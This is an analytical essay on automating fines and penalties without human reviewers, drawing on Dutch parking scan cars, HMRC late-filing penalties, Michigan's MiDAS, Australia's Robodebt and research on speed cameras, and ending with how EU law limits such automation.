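Under a strict limit, somebody who refuses to pay for parking could collect three fines and then park free for the rest of the fortnight. The limit should therefore pause further fines until an official has checked the first three and tried to reach the owner. If the fines are correct and the owner has had a fair chance to respond, fining can resume. Half an hour of an official's time costs €15 at €30 an hour, and the city would pay that only for drivers who reach the limit.

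### The worst total for one person

Both big cities charge the same for one fine, so a test based on the price of a fine would rate their stakes as equal. A better test asks how much one person could plausibly have to pay before somebody with the power to stop the process does so:

worst total = n × (F + s) + x

Here n is the largest number of fines the person could get, F is the fine, s is the surcharge on each, and x covers everything that follows, such as a clamp or a tow. "Plausible" means caused by a combination of ordinary failures that have already happened somewhere, such as a missing permit record and a notice nobody reads.

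For example, a car owner might spend three weeks in hospital while their car is parked on a street where they have a permit that is missing from the register. In the big city with the 14-day deadline, the car could collect one fine a day. If each notice carries the date of the scan and the city counts a fine as outstanding once payment is overdue, more than five would be outstanding after about 20 days. The city would clamp the car on day 21 and tow it the next day. Twenty-one fines, the clamp and the tow would come to €2,273.80, excluding surcharges. In the other big city, the fines would stop at €236.40 pending an investigation, and an objection would suspend payment.

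The council should decide how high the worst total may go, because the limit depends on how much hardship it is willing to risk. A sensible limit is what somebody with hardly any savings could pay without missing the rent. If the council chooses €250 and allows no surcharges or clamps on disputed fines, the circuit breaker has to stop at three fines. If it chooses €150, the circuit breaker has to stop at one fine.

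The council also needs to know how much of the total a successful appeal would give back. A city can refund fines and towing charges, but a refund does not restore a job that a driver lost because the car was towed. A large but refundable total may be acceptable if drivers don't have to pay until the appeal is over. A person needs to review the case before a licence is suspended, however small the fine that led to the suspension.

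This measure still allows cheap enforcement, though someone might object that it lets a few unlucky people determine policy for millions of ordinary fines. They could add that wardens on foot might also ticket a hospital patient's car every day, and few people would call for an end to parking tickets. But the measure only requires the city to find the point at which repeated small fines add up to a large penalty and to set a limit there, which costs far less than reviewing every case. A limit of three would have stopped the fines against the driver with the unrecorded number plate at €236.40, before six more fines and a wheel clamp.

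## What happened when penalties were issued with no reviewer

In Dutch parking enforcement, a person still approves each fine, but tax and benefit agencies in Britain, Michigan and Australia let computers issue penalties and debts that nobody had looked at. Courts and official inquiries later examined all three schemes, so these schemes are better evidence about full automation than parking schemes that still employ reviewers.

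The results varied enormously, depending in part on whether the rule could be applied without judgment, whether the agency had a record of the breach or inferred one, how much one person could lose, and whether appeals corrected the mistakes.

### Britain's penalty for a late tax return

HMRC, the British tax authority, sends people a notice to file a tax return. If the return has not arrived by the deadline, normally 31 January, HMRC's computer issues a £100 penalty. The only conditions are that the notice went out and that no return came back in time.

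The total grows if the person still does not file. After three months HMRC can charge £10 a day for up to 90 days. At six months, and again at twelve, it adds £300 or 5 per cent of the tax due, whichever is higher. Somebody who owes no tax at all can therefore reach £1,600 on a single return:

£100 + (90 × £10) + £300 + £300 = £1,600

The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a self-employed man whom HMRC charged £1,300 for one late return, the total under these rules after six months.

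People with large tax bills can lose far more. The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) concerns a man who did not file for the tax year 2012–13. HMRC charged him £100 in February 2014, and more penalties followed. In 2017 he tried to file, and HMRC calculated from his figures that he owed £5,744,219 in tax. Its system then automatically raised two further penalties, each 5 per cent of the tax, for a total of £574,422. These penalties were as simple to calculate as the £100 one, but they were too large to count as low stakes.

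### Whether an officer has to decide

A 1970 law required "an officer of the Board" to give the notice to file, and there can be no penalty without a valid notice. Some taxpayers therefore argued that a notice from a computer was invalid.

HMRC won the early cases in the higher courts. In *Donaldson v HMRC* (2016, discussed in Tax Journal), the Court of Appeal upheld late-filing penalties, including daily penalties, which are due only if HMRC decides to charge them. The court accepted that HMRC could make this decision once, in advance, for everyone who was three months late. In *Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that HMRC did not have to identify a "flesh and blood" officer who had issued the notice. But an officer still had to authorise the notice, and HMRC had to prove this if the taxpayer disputed it.

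HMRC would have lost Marano's case on this point. Its evidence was microfiche records and computer records of his account. The first tribunal inferred that HMRC staff must have written the program, because the alternatives were that somebody had hacked the computer or that it was programming itself. The Upper Tribunal described the inference about the notice as speculation, because HMRC had not even shown whose computers sent it.

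By then Parliament had changed the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows HMRC to do anything a tax officer can do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section counts as always having been in force, except for people who had already won on this point by March 2020.

The minister Jesse Norman told MPs that the changes "merely clarify legislation", according to the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020), and HMRC promised in *Income Tax automation challenges* (2020) that there would be no new obligations. Tax Journal objected that the government was changing the law retrospectively. The critics had the stronger case, because the Upper Tribunal would have allowed Marano's appeal without the new section. The section is also broader than originally planned. In a 2019 technical note, HMRC listed the functions that the law would cover,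 but the Act covers any tax function of an officer and gives a list only as examples.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Marano's appeal in July 2024, holding that HMRC no longer has to prove an officer's involvement. It did not decide whether the section would permit a process with no human involvement, and it said that Parliament had not meant to authorise artificial intelligence.

Years of litigation over who issued these notices revealed very little about whether the penalties were right. A reviewer who checked Marano's file against the deadline would have reached the same result as the computer, because no return had arrived. The reviewer might have used discretion, but HMRC's records rarely show that a taxpayer was in hospital in January. Taxpayers have to report that themselves, and they can appeal to HMRC and then to a tribunal if they had a reasonable excuse.

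### Penalties for people who owed no tax

A more justified criticism of the £100 penalty is that it falls on people with low incomes. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, published HMRC figures in 2023 showing that HMRC had charged hundreds of thousands of late-filing penalties to people whose incomes were too low for them to owe income tax. Most of these penalties were probably correct in law, since anyone who receives a notice to file has to do so. But a person living on £9,000 a year may find £100 hard to pay, and may not realise that they have to file a return even if they owe no tax.

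Before 2011, the law limited the fixed penalty to the amount of tax outstanding, so someone who owed no tax did not have to pay the penalty once they had filed their return. Parliament removed that limit, although a computer can apply it as easily as it can charge £100. Having a person review each case would not restore the limit's effect unless the reviewer could also waive penalties.

The government is replacing the £100 penalty with a points system that it introduced for VAT, the British sales tax, in January 2023. Taxpayers get a point for each late return and pay £200 only when they reach a threshold, which is two points for annual returns. The system was extended to income tax in April 2026, starting with self-employed people and landlords with incomes over £50,000. The government said in its November 2025 budget that from April 2027 it would cover everyone else who files a return.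 A person who misses one deadline will then pay nothing for filing late, so everyone will automatically get the leniency that an officer might have shown a first offender. The change helps people on low incomes less if they miss two deadlines, because they will owe £200 even if they have no tax to pay.

### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). In October 2013, the agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) puts its cost at $47 million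 and quotes a state report that describes the system as meant to run without human intervention.

Five people whom the agency had accused of fraud sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS reached such findings in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared what employers had paid with what claimants had reported. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who corresponded online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS treated a failure to reply as intentional fraud. It also found fraud if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was not intentional. The form did not warn claimants that failing to reply would count against them.

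Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no programming to establish it. The software followed "logic trees", written rules that led from each answer to an outcome. It usually made its findings at night, then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it began intercepting tax refunds, and the agency could later take money from wages.

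Sometimes the agency's own method created the mismatch. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. The agency spread wages evenly across the quarter, so a person who worked in April and was unemployed in June appeared to have worked in both months. It decided that Khadija Cole, one of the five, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, and demanded $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties. Hardly anyone outside a salaried job earns the same amount to the cent every week for 13 weeks. However, Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that she was innocent.

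### Re-examining the findings

The first results of a state review came out in December 2016. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found an error rate of 93 per cent in those the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then called for a review of all the other cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the final results for the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed.

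| How the agency first decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures include people who never objected, unlike a success rate on appeal. They measure the share of fraud findings that were wrong, but most of the people the system wrongly accused had still received benefits they were not entitled to. They or their employers had made a mistake, and they owed some money back, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

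Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals. But the agency resolved just 4,955 cases from this period through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. Many people did not know they had been accused, because letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380. The district court notes that she admitted deleting the agency's emails. She was no longer claiming benefits, so she had little reason to open them.

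Carr reports that people lost their homes, cars and credit ratings. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them, or nearly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The class was small partly because the state's highest court had excluded anyone the agency first took money from before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

A federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the procedure in 2023. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges noted that the agency had sent the four remaining claimants questionnaires and notices, given them 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal, and taken no money from them until months or years later. The court therefore held that two of the agency's managers had not violated any clearly established right, but it did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Michigan's formal right of appeal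 was generous, but it made no difference in 93 per cent of cases.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's scheme used the same shortcut as Michigan's on a far larger scale. Its benefits agency compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

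Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. The annual income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the software calculates that the agency overpaid A$450 each fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

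Staff had usually dealt with such mismatches by asking employers or recipients for evidence of fortnightly earnings. From 2015 the government removed most of that work, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients now had to explain the mismatch themselves, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, or did not see the letter, the agency kept the average. It also added a 10 per cent recovery fee to many debts. This fee was the only penalty in the strict sense, since the rest was a demand to repay benefits.

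In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato in this way was invalid. An average could not show what she had earned in any particular fortnight, so the official had no basis for finding that she owed anything. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month and promised refunds in May 2020.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis, but the proposal submitted to cabinet did not mention this. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

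Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Appeals also succeeded here, but they did not stop the scheme. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled several times from 2017 onwards that average income could not prove a debt. The agency applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed, did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them.

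### The four questions side by side

| Question | British late returns | Michigan | Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the rule rote? | Yes, apart from reasonable excuses | No, because fraud depends on intent | The benefit formula was, but the law did not allow averaging |
| Was the fact recorded? | Yes, the date a return arrived | No, the computer inferred fraud from silence or ticked boxes, and often inferred wages too | No, it inferred fortnightly income from a yearly total |
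| Was the worst loss small? | £100 at first, but £1,600 without any tax due and much more with a large bill | No | No |
| Did appeals work? | For people who knew they had an excuse and reported it | For the few who appealed | For individuals, but not for others with the same problem |

The British scheme does well on the first two questions, while the other two schemes fail all four or nearly all of them. Neither of those two would have passed the earlier test for a rote rule. Two teams of programmers might have agreed on how to average a year's income, but an audit of recipients' payslips would have exposed the mistake at once.

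The table also shows why it is not enough for the software to follow a written rule. Averaging is completely mechanical, and anyone can check the division, but it gives the right answer for a person with a steady wage, who is unlikely to be on and off benefits.

### Bad rules or missing reviewers

Defenders of full automation can fairly say that Michigan and Australia failed because of their rules. No law permitted Robodebt's income averaging, and a clerk dividing annual incomes by 26 by hand would have produced the same false debts. Britain's penalties were mostly correct even though it also had no reviewers.

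Michigan's own figures support this defence. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 fraud findings in cases that staff had handled to some extent. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of those reversals to the averaging of wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as MiDAS. If a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, the tree led to a fraud finding whether a person or a computer followed it.

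Unlike a logic tree, a person can notice that a rule is producing nonsense. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. At the start, the agency had rejected a suggestion from its consultants, CSG, that MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants, though in retrospect that reluctance was one of the agency's more accurate checks on fraud findings.

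The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators helped. To produce it, they would have had to catch about 86 per cent of the errors, assuming they received the same mix of cases as the computer and never dropped a true fraud. That figure probably overstates their contribution, because the agency did not divide the cases at random and staff involvement could mean very little. In one of the court's examples, an employee typed in a man's handwritten answers from two years before, and the computer closed the case as fraud about four hours later.

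Warnings also achieve nothing if managers ignore them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the Michigan agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice. In Australia, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers in early 2017 that the new system was creating false debts, but the scheme ran for more than two years after that. The staff's warnings in Michigan did work, but by then MiDAS had been issuing fraud findings for 22 months.

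An audit could have been much faster. If 85 per cent of the findings were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have contained about 42 wrong ones, and at an hour per case one person could have finished in less than two weeks. But the auditors would have needed weekly wage records and a proper definition of fraud. Auditors or reviewers who only checked that MiDAS had followed its logic trees would have passed nearly every case. Reviewers would have been useful in these schemes if they questioned the rule itself. An agency that wants this has to give a reviewer, an auditor or an appeals official the authority to question the rule and a way to stop the system.

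### Three cases that differ in too many ways

The Michigan and Australian schemes are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often full automation fails. The British scheme is a useful comparison because roughly a million people miss the deadline each year, but most of what the courts have written about it concerns whether notices were valid. No published audit like Michigan's shows what share of the £100 penalties HMRC should have cancelled.

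The cases also cannot show which of the four questions matters most, because the answers tend to go together. Michigan and Australia combined a doubtful inference with large sums and appeals that reached few people. A scheme that inferred facts but fined people only €20, or one that charged thousands for a breach nobody could dispute, would be more informative. Marano's penalties come close to the second kind, and the courts treated them as they would have treated a £100 penalty.

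The three schemes also do not isolate the effect of removing reviewers. Australia changed the evidence it relied on, the number of cases and the burden of proof at about the same time as it took staff off the work. Michigan could have learned much more at almost no cost by running a test before it switched on automatic findings. It could have sent a random 500 of its flagged cases to investigators, processed another 500 by computer without acting on the results, and then checked both groups against weekly wage records.

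## What is gained and lost by punishing far more breaches?

When the Australian government removed most of the staff work from Robodebt, the number of cases grew as much as fiftyfold. An increase that large needs a justification even if every penalty is correct. A city that can fine nearly everyone who speeds or overstays a parking limit has to ask what the extra fines achieve, and whether the people who wrote the rule meant it to be enforced so completely.

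Human review limits the number of fines only when reviewers work slowly. If Steve Silva of Modesto took three hours to review his 40 cars, checking 4 million Dutch scan-car flags at that pace would take 300,000 hours a year, or about 175 full-time staff. Eight people could do it at 20 images a minute, even with four images per case. A city could therefore issue far more fines by removing reviewers who work at Silva's pace, but removing quick reviewers would barely change the number.

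Enforcement can also grow a great deal with reviewers in place. In the United States, 183 communities had speed cameras in 2022, and Smart Cities Dive reports 338 speed-camera programmes in 2025. A person usually still approves each fine.

### Fewer crashes

New York City installed 2,000 speed cameras in stages between 2014 and 2023, so researchers could separate the cameras' effect from other changes on the roads. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) does this with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in crashes where cameras had been installed with the change over the same period where they had not. The data cover 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. Collisions fell by an average of 5 per cent a month and injuries by 2.5 per cent, which compounds to falls of 30 and 16 per cent over seven months.

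Cities tend to put cameras where there have been many crashes, and crashes often fall after a bad year even without a camera. The staggered rollout reduces this problem if the places that got cameras later had similar crash records. Injuries fell less than collisions, which is a little odd because slower cars should hurt fewer people when they do crash.

Older research supports this. *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, cites a pooled analysis in which cameras cut all crashes by 19 per cent and serious or fatal ones by 21 per cent. Average-speed checks, which time a car between two points, achieved larger cuts of 30 and 56 per cent respectively.

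*Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026) found 94 studies and pooled the 13 with suitable data. Mean speed fell by 7.57 km/h (95 per cent confidence interval 4.66 to 10.48). The paper also cites an estimate that each extra km/h raises the risk of an injury crash by about 3 per cent. On that estimate, the fall in speed should prevent about a fifth of injury crashes, which is close to SWOV's figures.

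The results varied widely between studies. Amancio and colleagues write that every study found a reduction in speed, but their own table includes an American study in which cars' mean speed rose by 3.5 per cent. Many drivers also brake for the camera and accelerate after passing it, sometimes to a higher speed than before. Drivers have much less to gain from doing this under an average-speed check, which may be why it works better.

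More cameras do not always make a road safer. Speed cameras in Barcelona cut injury collisions by 27 per cent after two years and brought a net benefit of €6.8 million, but had no effect on the city's arterial roads, according to *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions*.

Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, reviewed 38 studies, nearly all of which compared junctions with and without cameras, before and after installation. Injury crashes fell by 20 per cent and right-angle crashes by 24 per cent, but rear-end crashes rose by 19 per cent, presumably because more drivers braked hard at the lights. Right-angle crashes, in which one car hits another from the side, are usually worse, so the trade-off is probably worthwhile. But only five of the 38 studies had a low risk of bias, and in the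 studies with better controls the fall in right-angle crashes was not statistically significant.

Together, these studies provide good evidence for speed cameras and weaker evidence for red-light cameras. They don't support removing reviewers, since Cohn and colleagues describe a process in which somebody reviews the evidence before a ticket goes out. They also don't support issuing more parking fines, because overstaying rarely injures anyone, though such fines may free up bays.

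### What one ticket does to a driver

The best evidence on how drivers respond to automatic fines comes from Ricany, a town of 16,000 people outside Prague. Its cameras record the speed of every passing car, so *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) could follow more than a million cars over several years, including those that never got a ticket.

The system automatically tickets any car travelling more than 14 km/h over the limit, a cutoff that drivers do not know. Drivers just above and just below the cutoff behaved almost the same way, but only those above it got a ticket. Comparing the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore shows the effect of the ticket itself.

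After a ticket, the share of trips above the limit fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the chance of getting another ticket fell by 70 per cent. Drivers also slowed down in other camera zones and showed no sign of compensating by speeding elsewhere. In a second analysis, which followed the same cars before and after the ticket was delivered, drivers slowed at once and had not sped up again two years later.

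The size of the fine mattered much less. It rose from about $40 to $85 at a second, higher cutoff, but on average the increase had no statistically significant extra effect. The published version calls the extra effect small and imprecisely estimated. When driving conditions favoured speeding, higher fines did make a clear difference, so they may still be useful against the most aggressive drivers.

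Dušek and Traxler attribute these results to learning. Drivers who get a ticket learn that the limit is enforced, but not where the cutoff lies. Most of those who slowed down therefore ended up slightly under the legal limit, and drivers did not settle just below the cutoff.

If that is right, the first fine produces most of the change in behaviour, but only once the driver has received it. Eight more fines issued before the driver opens the first letter can't change how they drive in the meantime. Later fines can still help, since drivers who reoffended in Ricany had slowed only modestly after their first ticket and slowed further after the second. A city that wants to change behaviour should therefore spend money on sending the first notice quickly before it tries to catch every breach.

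### A €200 fine at 1 per cent and at 90 per cent

Suppose a council sets a €200 fine for overstaying in a parking bay, and its wardens catch 1 per cent of overstays. Each overstay then costs a driver €2 on average. If the council buys scan cars that catch 90 per cent, the average cost rises ninetyfold to €180, though the council never voted for that increase.

A driver who overstays 20 times a year used to get one fine every five years and would now get 18 a year, totalling €3,600. Most drivers would stop long before that, as the ones in Ricany did. But some would give up two-minute overstays that bothered nobody, and those who carried on might include people who had misunderstood the sign.

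Economists, among them Polinsky and Steven Shavell, have studied how to adjust a sanction when the state catches only some offenders. The basic answer is to divide the harm a breach does, h, by the chance of detecting it, p:

fine = h ÷ p

The table applies this to an overstay that costs other people €20 in time spent looking for a space.

| Share of breaches caught | Average cost of a breach at a €200 fine | Fine that keeps the old average of €2 | Fine that matches €20 of harm |
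| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | €2 | €200 | €2,000 |
| 10% | €20 | €20 | €200 |
| 50% | €100 | €4 | €40 |
| 90% | €180 | €2.22 | €22.22 |

The last two columns differ widely. If the council intended an overstay to cost €2 on average, the new fine should be €2.22, which would barely cover the cost of sending the letter. If an overstay does €20 of harm, the old fine was far too low when wardens caught 1 per cent of overstays, and is now nine times too high. A critic therefore needs to show more than a rise in the expected cost, because it may have been too low before.

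Either way, €200 is too much at 90 per cent detection. The council can lower the fine, and the evidence from Ricany suggests that this would weaken deterrence only a little. However, that evidence covers speeding fines of $40 and $85, and a €2 parking fine may not work as well.

### When nearly everyone is caught

The same mismatch is more dangerous in criminal law. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Bambauer, 2024) considers searches, such as DNA matching, in which a computer looks through a mass of data for traces of a particular crime and shows the police only the likely offender. Bambauer thinks these searches are dangerous because they detect crime so well. Most critics object instead that they invade privacy, though Bambauer thinks they can intrude less than ordinary police work.

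Bambauer describes an unspoken bargain in the United States. Criminal laws are broad, sentences are harsh and the police largely choose whom to pursue, but most people who break the law are never caught. Near-perfect detection ends the bargain. If almost everyone has committed some offence, almost everyone depends on officials' leniency, which a government can withhold from people it dislikes.

Bambauer would keep the technology and change the law. Courts would require the police to use the technology even-handedly and allow arrest and imprisonment only for conduct bad enough to deserve them. If the police held back because a search would catch too many people, legislators should narrow or repeal the offence.

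A council could use one of Bambauer's tests. If people are uncomfortable with the idea of catching everyone who commits a minor offence, it probably should not be a crime, and the state should consider warnings or civil fines instead. A €50 parking fine is already close to what Bambauer would use instead of criminal punishment. The argument therefore gives little reason to stop automated parking fines, but a strong reason to stop jailing people who cannot pay them.

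Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, had earlier grouped red-light cameras with bars that record customers' driving licences and the music industry's automated searches for illegal copies. Mulligan asks in the subtitle when to limit technology and when to use it. This is more useful than asking whether perfect enforcement, meaning the punishment of every breach or nearly every one, is good or bad in general, because the answer may differ between red lights and copied songs.

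### Breaches that ought to go unpunished

Some breaches do no harm, and a few do good. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) contrast perfect enforcement with the level that would be best for society, which they call ideal enforcement. *Ideal enforcement* gives the example of a driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist who has fallen over. Other drivers cross it to give a cyclist more room or to get round a parked truck. The essay also mentions a suggestion that perfect compliance with existing road rules could cut deaths by just over half, which would be a large benefit compared with some lost convenience.

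Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its own law to the maximum, even if the law is just and the state has unlimited resources. Other considerations can override this duty, and Thomas wants only to establish an outer limit, so a city could still enforce its speed limits far more than it does now.

A more practical difficulty is that lawmakers may have made the rule too strict on purpose. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, argues that they sometimes get the behaviour they want by writing a stricter rule. A council that wants traffic to move at 60 mph might post a limit of 55, because it expects drivers to go a little over. A camera that fines people at 56 would then enforce a lower limit than the council wanted.

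The council can correct this by posting the limit it actually wants, which is more honest than relying on officers to ignore a lower one. Law & Liberty's *More on the Moderate Violation of Speeding Laws* describes a hypothetical system of strict enforcement in which the limit might be 77 mph and motorists would drive at 72 to 75 to avoid a ticket.

A published tolerance does much the same, but Dušek and Traxler give a reason to keep it secret. Drivers in Ricany slowed to below the limit partly because they did not know how far above it they could go without being fined. If the town announced the 14 km/h margin, many would probably settle at 13 over. The better solution is to publish a small tolerance that covers measurement error, perhaps 3 km/h, and charge very little for the next few km/h. That keeps some pressure on drivers to slow down without hiding the rule from them.

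Publishing the cameras' locations seems to do less harm. The College of Policing's *Speed cameras* reports no evidence that hidden and visible cameras differ in their effect on speeding or collisions.

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, raises a longer-term worry by comparing law to evolution, in which species adapt because small variations arise and the useful ones survive. Similarly, people who break a rule can reveal that it has become unfair, and Custers fears that perfect enforcement would remove those signals. Stanford CIS (2010) recalls law professor Lawrence Lessig's related concern that civil disobedience is impossible once technology prevents the forbidden act, as it would have been for Rosa Parks if she had been unable to reach her seat.

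This objection is strong against a car that cannot exceed the limit but weak against a camera, because a driver can still speed past the camera, pay the fine and complain about the rule. Heavy enforcement may expose a bad rule sooner, because so many people are penalised under it at once. Western Australia's 31,000 notices in a month probably drew more attention to drivers' liability for passengers' seat belts than occasional roadside stops would have.

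### Warning first

A city can also forgive the first breach and send a warning letter. If drivers slow down because they learn that somebody is watching, a warning should have much the same effect as a ticket, without charging anyone who made an honest mistake. But Dušek and Traxler compared drivers who got a ticket with drivers who got nothing, so they cannot show that a warning would work. Amancio and colleagues report that speeds usually fall further when ticketing begins than during a warning period, and that there is very little research on warning periods.

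A city could find out cheaply whether warnings work as well as fines by randomly assigning first offenders to receive one or the other and comparing the two groups' driving over the next year. Even if warnings worked only three-quarters as well, they might be the better choice for parking, where a repeat offence does little damage. The city should probably still fine someone caught driving 30 km/h over the limit outside a school.

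### Fines as income

Many drivers suspect that cameras are meant to raise money. Even an executive at Verra Mobility, a leading supplier of enforcement systems, told Smart Cities Dive that the industry needs to build trust that its programmes are about safety. Streetsblog USA's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?* (2024) describes a critical report. The report accepts that speed cameras reduce collisions by 20 to 37 per cent, but argues that police can still stop drivers on a pretext, so cameras may add millions of fines without removing the biased stops that Joh hoped they would replace.

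It is less clear how often cities make a profit. Cohn and colleagues found that red-light programmes tend to cost more than they bring in, though few studies examined the question. But Baltimore's speed-camera tickets would have brought in $28 million in one year if everyone had paid.

Profit from fines is most likely to distort enforcement once a council relies on it. Suppose a council budgets for €5 million in speeding fines and drivers then slow down, as they did in Ricany. The cameras have succeeded, but the council now has a budget shortfall. It can make up the shortfall by moving cameras from the most dangerous roads to places where drivers easily miss a change in the limit. If a camera produces large numbers of fines year after year, the council should suspect a confusing sign or a badly designed road.

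Dutch law limits this incentive for parking. Municipalities may charge drivers the cost of issuing the fine but may not profit from it, and the fine may not exceed the national ceiling of €78.80 mentioned earlier. If a scheme costs €3 million a year and issues 50,000 fines, each fine can be at most €60. If the same cars and staff then catch twice as many people, the maximum falls to €30. The cost limit therefore lowers the fine as detection rises, roughly as the economists' formula recommends.

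A cost cap has weaknesses too. If drivers in the example learned to pay and the number of fines fell to 20,000, each fine would cost €150 to issue, far above the ceiling. The municipality would have to cover the difference from taxes or run fewer cars. It is reasonable to ask a council to make that choice, but it would be an unwelcome result of successful enforcement. A contractor's profit can also count as a cost, so the cap does little to restrain the company that runs the cars. Washington State's ban on paying suppliers a share of the fines deals with that problem more directly.

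### What the reviewer has to do with it

Dutch municipalities have kept their reviewers but already face the problems of outdated fines and lost leniency. A reviewer who confirms that a car overstayed by two minutes will approve the fine, however excessive. The student note *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* argues more generally that procedural safeguards alone cannot protect people from a state that punishes every breach.

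Removing the reviewer matters if the reviewer has been softening the rule. Silva rejected about a fifth of the cars caught on camera. If Modesto had dismissed him and changed nothing else, it would have issued about 25 per cent more fines. It could have kept much of his leniency by writing a margin of tolerance into the software.

Reviewers can also slow the spread of enforcement to new offences. A city that wants its bus-lane cameras to catch illegal U-turns as well has to find people to check the new cases, and may decide not to bother. Without reviewers, the supplier could add the offence in a software update. Under the conservation principle, this kind of friction is worth preserving, but paying people to approve photographs is an expensive way to do it. The council could instead require a public vote before the system enforces any new offence, and another whenever the number of fines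 rises more than, say, 20 per cent above the forecast.

Bambauer's fear of selective leniency is a slight reason to remove the reviewer. An official who can quietly drop cases has few favours to give when a city catches one overstay in a hundred, but can help almost anyone who overstays when it catches 90. A city that keeps reviewers under near-complete detection should therefore record who dropped each case and why, and have an auditor check whether councillors and their friends are among those let off.

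## What the law allows

The law may require a city to keep its human reviewers even if the city thinks they aren't worth their wages. Legislators have used four criteria to limit full automation: how much a decision affects the person, whether an official would have had any discretion, whether a statute permits automation, and whether the person can reach a human afterwards. Most countries combine at least two of these.

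### Small fines under EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affect them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so an agency has to comply even if nobody complains.

A €50 parking fine has a legal effect because it creates a debt that the state can enforce. A decision with a legal effect doesn't also have to be significant to fall under the article. The test of significance applies to decisions without a legal effect, such as a bank's refusal to lend. A lawyer could argue that "similarly" implies that legal effects must be serious too. But the Dutch government wrote an exception for speeding fines, which it would hardly have needed if small fines fell outside the article.

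Decisions in a driver's favour are easier to automate. *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken (2025)*, written for the tax office, explains that an automated decision not to select a tax return for checking normally has no significant effect, so Article 22 does not apply. By the same reasoning, scan-car software can discard a flag by itself, even where the law allows only a person to turn a flag into a fine.

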